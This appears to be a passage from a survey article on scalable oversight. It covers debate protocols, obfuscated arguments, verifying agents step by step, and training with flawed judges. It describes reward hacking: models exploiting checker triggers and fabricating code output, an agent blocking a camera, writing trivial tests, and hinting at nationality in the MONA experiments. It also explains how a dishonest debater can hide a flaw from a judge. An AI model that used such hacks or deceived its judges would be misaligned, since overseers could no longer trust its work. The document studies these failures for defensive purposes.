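| Iterated amplification | A question into easier questions | A person, then models that imitate a person with helpers | The easier answers are enough, and copying errors don't build up |
| Recursive reward modelling | The evaluation of an agent's work into simpler tasks | A person, helped by agents trained on narrower tasks | Evaluating work is easier than producing it |
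| Factored evaluation | An argument into steps | Different people, who each see one step | An argument is sound if every step looks sound by itself |
| Debate | A dispute into narrower disputes | A person, who judges the last one | The honest debater can find a flaw if there is one |

In an idealised mathematical model, a judge who reads a single proof can settle any problem in the class NP. Irving and colleagues show that a judge of the same ability who watches a perfectly played debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But perfect play may require more computation than any real debater has.

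### Film reviews judged one step at a time

Ought (2020) tested factored evaluation on claims about film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review, wrote a claim that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and supported it with subclaims and quotations. Another expert added quotations against the claim. Judges who hadn't read the review then each rated one step, such as whether the quotations supported a subclaim. The method used the minimum rule, accepting a claim only if every step passed.

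The 49 arguments had about four steps each. With settings chosen afterwards to accept few false claims, the method rejected 24 of the 25 false claims but also 14 of the 24 true ones, for a discrimination of 0.38. With another plausible setting, it rejected 16 of the false claims and 12 of the true ones, and discrimination fell to 0.14. Judges disagreed widely about the same steps, so the results depended heavily on how Ought combined their ratings.

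In eight of the nine false passes, judges overlooked missing evidence. For example, one claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. But he was excited about its artistic treatment of history, so the subclaims didn't support the conclusion. A judge saw the step that joined the subclaims to the conclusion and passed it. The opposing expert couldn't point out the gap, because the rules allowed only quotations and no sentence in the review stated what was missing.

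Splitting also removed context. One false claim was that a film's activists were at high school, supported by quotations that called them "kids" and "brats". The full review showed that they were older, partly by mentioning that one was a college graduate, but that evidence was hard to fit into a short quotation.

### A flaw that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges, and describes fixes to several problems with the rules. One problem was that a dishonest debater could make claims that were each true but misleading together, much like a relational fault. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question about which answer the claims supported, so that the honest debater could dispute the inference.

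They had no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments for a false conclusion, in which almost every step is sound and neither debater knows where the flaw is.

Such arguments are easy to construct in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that neither side can settle, then argues for "A" and for "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The debater can split each of them in the same way, and after seven rounds there are 128 steps, of which one is false. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but each step is equally likely to be the false one.

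If an argument has 100 steps and one such flaw, a step picked at random is 99% likely to be sound, but the argument is invalid. The next table compares this argument with a sound one of the same length, using judge A from the earlier tables, who flags 90% of faulty steps and 1% of correct ones.

| What the judge reads | Flawed argument rejected | Sound argument rejected | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
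| One step, chosen by an opponent who can locate any flaw | 90% | 1% | 0.89 |
| All 100 steps | 96% | 63% | 0.33 |
| One step, chosen at random | 1.9% | 1% | 0.009 |

The first row shows that debate is appealing because it avoids the false alarms that accumulate when a judge reads everything. The figure is slightly too favourable to debate, since a dishonest opponent of a sound argument would choose the step most likely to confuse the judge. If the opponent can't locate the flaw in an unsound argument, debate does no better than the last row.

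The honest debater can say that there must be a flaw somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. The debaters' probabilities don't resolve this either. If errors are independent, the judge would have to be 99.95% sure of each of the 100 steps to be 95% sure of the whole. Barnes and Christiano found that judges often needed at least 99% confidence in a single step to favour the honest side, and consider this unreasonable to expect.

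They conclude that debate can be trusted with arguments short enough for a search to find a single flaw, and with arguments that fail only if they contain many flaws. If an argument of 100 steps fails only when at least 20 are wrong, checking ten steps at random finds an error in a failed argument about 90% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had studied, but they didn't systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. They believe the problem also limits iterated amplification, which splits questions in the same way.

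### Prover-estimator debate

Debaters can avoid the problem by writing out the whole argument in a form that people can check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives rules under which an honest debater can always win with a feasible amount of computation, but the rules require this full written argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument may be far too long to write, even when the model's own reasoning is short.

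Prover-estimator debate keeps the splitting but changes the critic's task. The prover, Alice, defends an answer. The estimator, Bob, only gives probabilities and doesn't have to find a flaw.

1. Alice states her answer, and Bob gives a probability that the main claim is true.
2. Alice splits the claim into a few subclaims and says whether Bob's probability was too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together. If these imply a different probability for the main claim, Alice gains the difference if she predicted its direction, and loses it if she predicted the opposite.
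4. Alice picks one subclaim, and the process repeats.
5. Once the claim is small enough, a person judges it directly, and Alice and Bob settle up against that verdict.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Later rounds count for more, so Bob can't gain from a false estimate that is exposed only at the end.

To see why this helps, suppose that Alice presents the flawed 100-step argument all at once. Bob says that each step is 99% likely to be true but that exactly one is false, so the conclusion is false. Alice can now pick a step and say that Bob's 99% is too low. She gains 0.01 if the step is sound, as it is 99 times in 100, and loses 0.99 if it's the flawed one. On average she gains nothing unless she knows where the flaw is.

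### Arguments that depend on every step

Bob could give the same answers about a sound argument. His estimate for each step would then be wrong by only one percentage point, but his estimate for the conclusion would be completely wrong. An honest Alice could prove only the one-point error on a single step.

The protocol therefore needs a condition that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most

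ρ × ε

Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works. Someone would have to overturn 50 of the favourable studies, a quarter of them, to remove the majority. An ε of 1/4 is therefore enough to change the conclusion with certainty, so ρ is 4.

For a sound argument that needs all 100 of its steps, ρ is 100. If each step has a 1% chance of failing and no two ever fail together, the conclusion always fails. No split into 100 parts can have a higher ρ, because the conclusion can't change unless at least one part does.

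The theorem has two halves:

- **An honest prover can win.** If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her splits are ρ-stable, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of splitting, whatever Bob does.
- **A dishonest prover can't do as well.** For any strategy of Alice's, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average payoff to the share of questions she answers correctly, multiplied by 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error.

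For instance, if Alice is right on 80% of questions, she can earn only about 80% of what an honest prover earns. The second half holds even if her splits are unstable, so the protocol may reject sound arguments but doesn't reward obfuscated ones. Bob needs only modestly more computation than Alice, provided each split has few parts. The computation grows exponentially with the number of parts, so a split into 100 parts would be infeasible.

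Alice could instead halve the 100-step argument seven times. Both halves must be true, so ρ is 2 at each level and her guaranteed payoff is 1/2^8, or 1/256. Training on such a weak signal would take hundreds of debates, which is no better than checking steps at random. If each claim has three true subclaims, any two of which are enough to establish it, ρ is 1.5. Seven levels then give a payoff of about 1/26, even though the argument has 2,187 pieces at the bottom level.

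Long chains in which every step matters, such as mathematical proofs, are therefore the arguments that fail the condition in practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking the mathematical claims with Lean and using debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

The theorem concerns average rewards, so it doesn't guarantee the right verdict in any particular debate. It shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but not that training will find it. It also assumes that the person's final verdicts are correct. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) objects that experts may still disagree on some small questions, such as how relevant an experiment is to whether a model is scheming. A version from July 2026 corrects an error in the theorem's original proof that came from the paper's definition of stability.

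### Does debate help judges?

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming and logic problems and a weaker model judge whether each solution was correct. In the baseline, the judge read the solution and its author's defence of it. In debate, it also read the arguments of a critic, who could agree or disagree. The table shows the change in the judge's macro-F1.

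| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

In the first three pairs, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more correct ones. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. This explanation is tentative because it is based on only five pairs.

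Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from a single critique. The judge also saw the whole problem and solution throughout. The experiment therefore supports giving judges a capable critic, but it provides little evidence about whether narrowing a dispute to one small point works.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

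### Splitting the questions, the answer or the evidence

One reason to split a large judgement is practical, since small questions are cheaper to label, as Wu and colleagues found with books, and easier to audit. Ought's researchers, for example, could trace each wrong verdict to the step that caused it. But a judge that sees only one piece can't tell how it relates to the others. Recent experiments suggest that whether splitting helps depends largely on what is split.

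Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026), in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, had judges answer long checklists either in one call or a few questions per call. Every call included the complete evidence. The table gives the judges' agreement with experts as kappa. In the middle column, the single call had as large a computing budget as all the smaller calls combined.

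| Work graded | Judge | One call | One call, larger budget | Several calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A research replication, 116 criteria | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.604 | 0.598 | 0.789 |
| Legal documents | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.612 | 0.628 | 0.655 |
| Clinical trials, 22 questions | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.416 |

Extra computation barely improved the single call, so the difficulty seems to come from giving many verdicts at once. Stronger judges gained nothing from splitting the 22 clinical questions, which they could already handle together. In one comparison, kappa was lower with one criterion per call (0.73) than with 32 (0.86). Breaking a single criterion into smaller checks usually made no difference or reduced agreement.

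When a judge splits an answer into parts and checks each one, it can miss what the answer leaves out. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether judges could tell if short answers were fully supported by a reference answer. In one dataset, ASQA, half of the answers were complete and half covered only part of the reference. The table gives the judges' accuracy.

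| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the answer into claims and check each | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| Judge the answer as a whole | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| Split the reference and look for each claim in the answer | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% |

GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers when it split each answer into claims, because every claim it checked was correct. Splitting the reference instead gave it a list of what the answer should contain, so it could detect omissions. This requires a complete reference, which judges of new work often lack. The test also favours splitting the reference, because Zhang made the incomplete answers by keeping half of the reference's content. On another dataset, where the bad answers were common misconceptions, splitting the answer worked at least as well as judging it whole.

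Splitting the evidence is riskier, because it works only if someone knows in advance what must be reported from each part. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, studied models that solve tasks, but the same problem applies to judges. Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in a long list, and one worker reads 3, 8 and 9 while another reads 5, 6 and 7. If each reports its own second-smallest number, the results are 8 and 6, and the right answer, 5, cannot be recovered from them. If each reports its two smallest numbers, the answer is easy to find.

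Xu and colleagues found that, on very long inputs, a weaker model reading the input in pieces could beat a stronger one reading it all at once, because models got worse as the input grew. Their models date from 2024, so newer ones can probably read much more before they get worse. When the task depends heavily on connections between pieces, splitting the input loses information that models can't recover, even if they make no mistakes on the individual pieces.

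Fact-checkers face the same tradeoff. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) notes that studies disagree about whether splitting claims helps, and suggests that it helps only when each part has its own matching evidence and reliable labels. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) still splits claims, because the parts make a verdict easier to inspect, but rescores the evidence for each part using the full claim as context. This restores some of the lost context, but it doesn't catch a statement that the evidence supports but an undisclosed fact would defeat.

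## What long-running agents demand of a judge

Debate and similar plans mostly deal with finished answers. A judge of a long-running agent may also have to correct mistakes during the run, and developers may use its verdicts to choose between runs or to train the agent. When a run lasts hundreds of steps, these uses require lower error rates than a short test can confirm.

### When checking each step helps

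Dastidar gives a condition for when it is worth checking and correcting an agent's steps. Suppose the agent gets each step right with probability p. The judge flags a share c of the wrong steps, and the agent repairs a share r of those. The judge also flags a share f of the correct steps, and the attempted correction damages a share b of these. The probability that a step is right after checking is

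p′ = p × (1 − f × b) + (1 − p) × c × r

Checking therefore helps only if

(1 − p) × c × r > p × f × b

The left side is the share of steps that the loop repairs, and the right side is the share it damages. A better agent makes fewer mistakes to repair, so a judge that helps a weak agent can harm a strong one. The next table uses judge A from the earlier tables, which flags 90% of wrong steps and 1% of correct ones. It assumes that the agent repairs half of the flagged wrong steps and damages a fifth of the flagged correct ones.

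| Agent | Steps right, unchecked | Steps right, checked | Task length | Tasks completed, unchecked | Tasks completed, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 95% | 97.1% | 10 steps | 60% | 74% |
| Strong | 99.9% | 99.7% | 500 steps | 61% | 28% |

With these rates, checking stops helping once the agent gets about 99.6% of steps right. To help the strong agent, the judge would have to flag fewer than about 0.23% of correct steps.

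The condition also applies to checks of finished work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents that checked their own solutions to command-line tasks. The agents detected 61% of their wrong solutions, repaired 49% of those and accepted 90% of their correct ones. Accuracy rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one.

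The published rates imply that only about 31% of the first solutions were correct, so most of them needed repair. Even if every false alarm had ruined a correct solution, the share of correct solutions would have fallen by only about three percentage points. Passing the agents' own checks was still weak evidence of success, since only 52% of the solutions that passed were correct.

*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where checking and repairing answers lowered accuracy. A small Qwen model answered grade-school mathematics problems in a stress test with a deliberately mismatched prompt. Without repairs, 70.0% of its answers were right. Accuracy fell to 69.0% when the model kept repairing an answer until most of eight verdicts were favorable, and to 56.2% when at least seven had to be. When the model made five repairs regardless of the verdicts,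 accuracy fell to 11.6%.

In a more favourable setting, five repairs raised accuracy from 74.0% to 87.5%, even though the judge's discrimination was slightly lower there (0.39) than in the stress test (0.46). The difference in results came from the repairs, so a developer can't tell from the judge's accuracy alone whether a correction loop will help.

Wu and colleagues therefore suggest repairing an answer only while the probability that it is right is below

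α / (α + β)

Here α is the chance that a repair fixes a wrong answer and β is the chance that it spoils a right one. The threshold was 95% in the favourable setting and 29% in the stress test. Following this rule with estimated rates gave 72.2% in the stress test, not significantly better than making no repairs.

Which model does the checking may also matter. In the system from Dastidar's company, a small specialised judge caught 8 of 40 wrong spreadsheets, and the agent repaired 6 of them. The judge flagged none of the 357 correct ones, so the repairs raised the score by 1.5 percentage points. When the model that had written the spreadsheets checked them instead, the number of repairs fell to 2. This was a single run, and the two checkers differed in training as well as in whether they had written the spreadsheets.

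### Proving that false alarms are rare

Suppose an operator will accept false alarms on at most 5% of clean runs of 500 steps. If errors are independent, the false-alarm rate per step, f, must satisfy

1 − (1 − f)^500 ≤ 0.05

The limit is about one false alarm in 10,000 clean steps. To show with 95% confidence that a judge meets this limit, the operator needs to run it on about 29,000 clean steps without a single false alarm. A judge exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing that test.

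| Steps per run | Highest false-alarm rate per step | Clean steps needed, with no alarm | Clean runs needed, with no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 195 | 584 | 59 |
| 50 | 1 in 975 | 2,920 | 59 |
| 500 | 1 in 9,750 | 29,200 | 59 |

Testing a judge on whole runs takes 59 clean runs, whatever their length. At 500 steps each, those runs contain 29,500 steps, and testing on separate steps takes almost as many. Steps from short runs may be easier to collect, but testing on them can't reveal false alarms that occur only when the judge has a long history to read.

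The whole-run test also works when a judge's errors are correlated across steps, as long as the runs are independent of one another and typical of the agent's real work. Suppose a judge raises at least one false alarm on one run in ten and none on the rest. It breaks the 5% limit, but if the 29,200 clean steps came from six very long runs, it would have a 53% chance of raising no alarm. With 59 separate runs, that chance would be 0.2%.

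The step requirement can also be too strict, because false alarms can cluster in a few runs. A judge that flags one clean step in 1,000 would still meet the operator's limit if all its false alarms fell in 5% of the runs.

A small test can miss a false-alarm rate high enough to matter on long runs. Dastidar's test produced no false alarms on 357 correct spreadsheets, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.8%. A judge that wrongly flagged 0.8% of correct steps, with independent errors, would flag more than 98% of correct 500-step runs.

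A good judge can also fail the test. A judge that flags 2.5% of clean runs, half the permitted rate, has a 78% chance of flagging at least one of the 59. If the test allows one false alarm, it needs 93 clean runs instead of 59.

The operator also has to show that the judge catches faults. If the judge flags all 59 faulty runs in a test, its true miss rate is probably no more than 5%. That bound applies only to faults like those in the test, so local, relational and omission faults need separate samples. Each sample needs clean controls like Mohammadi's. Scripted controls reduce labelling, though they may be easier to judge than an agent's real work.

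### Choosing among several runs

An operator can run an agent several times on the same task and keep the attempt that the judge scores highest. A judge that agrees well with a reference on average may still be a poor guide for this choice. Suppose it gives every attempt at an easy errand 90 points and every attempt at a hard one 40. If attempts at the easy errand are better, the scores track quality well overall, but the operator can't use them to choose between attempts at the same errand.

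*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured this effect on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest captured 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random one. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

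Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs.

Asking the judge to compare two answers directly helped. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible improvement that the judge's choices achieved rose from 21% to 61%. But 500 of the pairs were easy because they included a deliberately unhelpful answer, and Landesberg found that the gain didn't always carry over to choices among four answers.

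The experiment used chatbot answers, but the same check applies to agents. A developer should measure how well the judge ranks attempts at the same task, because a correlation across many tasks can come mostly from the judge giving lower scores on harder tasks.

### Why false passes are dangerous in training

When a judge supplies the reward in training, its errors can change the agent's behaviour. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built known errors into an otherwise perfect checker of sums and used it to train two small language models. The experiment with the word "python" that Gupta and Joshi describe comes from their study. The table shows typical results.

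| Error built into the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts answers that are close to the right one | Stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to almost zero |

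Random errors affect all wrong answers equally, so right answers still earn more reward on average. But if a judge consistently passes wrong answers that contain a particular trigger, attempts with that trigger earn more reward, and training makes them more common. Eventually almost every attempt gets a reward, and the rewards no longer favour correct work.

The damage depends on what accompanies the trigger. Models that learned to write "Certainly" mostly kept reasoning correctly, but those that learned to write "python" wrote what looked like code and made up its output.

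Systematic false rejections did less harm because the models could learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every correct answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

The error rate before training didn't predict these outcomes. In one test, Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept wrong answers on only one side of the right answer, which halved the range of wrong answers it accepted. The checker made fewer mistakes at first, but the models ended up worse. Using a perfect checker for one training step in ten mostly prevented the stalls, but preventing the collapse required using it for one step in two.

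Gupta and Joshi report that random errors can lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed, by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points in one study. But some systematic false passes do little damage. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on programming tasks with a widely used set of tests that accepts some wrong programs. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but on new tasks the model was only 0.2 points less accurate than one trained with much more thorough tests.

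The share of wrong programs that earned a reward didn't grow during the 400 training steps. The base model already made the same mistakes, and many different wrong programs passed. One likely reason is that no single habit earned a false pass on every task, the way writing "python" did.

An agent can claim to have completed any task, so OS-Shepherd's resistance to false claims could be especially valuable in training. But this is an extrapolation, since Gupta and Joshi found no studies of how errors in judging agents affect the agents' training.

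### Rewarding steps without rewarding their consequences

Training can also teach an agent to combine steps that each look acceptable into an undesired strategy. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking if the strategy earns a high reward only because at least two steps work together. Such a strategy resembles a relational fault, except that training has reinforced it.

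In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose an action at step t that maximises the total of the present and later rewards:

r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces the later rewards with an approval score:

r(t) + a(t)

Here a(t) is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer, either a person or a learned judge, makes this estimate without seeing what happens next. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look useful to the overseer.

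Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the method in three settings:

- **Writing tests, then code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming task, then wrote a program and earned a reward if it passed them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests. MONA led to a lower measured reward but better programs, according to separate tests.
- **Reviewing loan applications.** A model summarised an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.
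- **Pushing boxes past a camera.** A simple agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the task. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in two boxes, while MONA taught it to push in one.

In the two language-model settings, both methods used the same rewards for each step. The reward for writing tests, for example, ignored whether they were too easy. MONA prevented the hack, even though the overseer couldn't detect it, because writing easy tests no longer earned any of the later reward for passing them.

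The approval must not depend on outcomes. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary. The model learned to hint at nationality again, because the hints influenced the copy. This requirement rules out step labels based on the outcomes of sampled completions, which many process reward models use.

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take one step, such as a program that lists the expected output of each test. It also doesn't help a judge detect relational faults that arise by accident, such as train and hotel bookings for different weekends. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

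The main drawback of MONA is that the agent can't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. The MONA paper gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, making a move that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. In early 2025, the paper presented MONA as preparation for more capable systems and didn't recommend it for existing ones.

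It is also unclear how well MONA works with a learned judge as the overseer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested this on the box-pushing task. In the original study's data for a neural-network agent, ordinary training produced hacking in 91.5% of runs, and MONA with ideal approval produced none. With Heath's best learned overseer, the agent didn't hack either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with ideal approval. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, so they may have learned too little to do the task or to hack it.

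### Rubrics and tests aimed at the weak points

Improving a judge's instructions can reduce false passes without changing the model. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) had software repeatedly rewrite the rubric for a judge with 7 billion parameters. The software used runs with known outcomes to find instructions that led to more accurate verdicts.

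On new customer-service runs, the judge passed 9 of 52 failed runs (17.3%) with a general rubric and 6 (11.5%) with the new one. This is a reduction of a third, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half. The new rubric caused no additional errors, but a difference of three runs could easily be due to chance. The true rate of false passes with the new rubric could be anywhere from about 5% to 23%.

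Better tests could show which part of a judge needs repair. Judges did worse on OSWorld's longer runs, but those runs may also have failed more often. To isolate the effect of length, a developer could lengthen clean runs with harmless steps, such as opening and closing a help page. The developer could then copy each run and plant one fault in the copy. Suppose a judge flags 10% of clean runs at 50 steps. If its errors are independent from step to step, it should flag about 65% at 500 steps. If they depend only on the task, the figure should stay near 10%. The faulty copies would show whether the judge also misses more faults in longer runs.

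A developer could test whether a judge accounts for order by rearranging the steps of a run. The verdict should stay the same when the swapped steps don't affect each other, such as copying two unrelated files, but change when they do, such as copying records and erasing the original. Using both kinds of swap would expose judges that ignore order as well as those that distrust any unusual order. Added and rearranged steps may look artificial, so the developer would still need to confirm the results on real runs.
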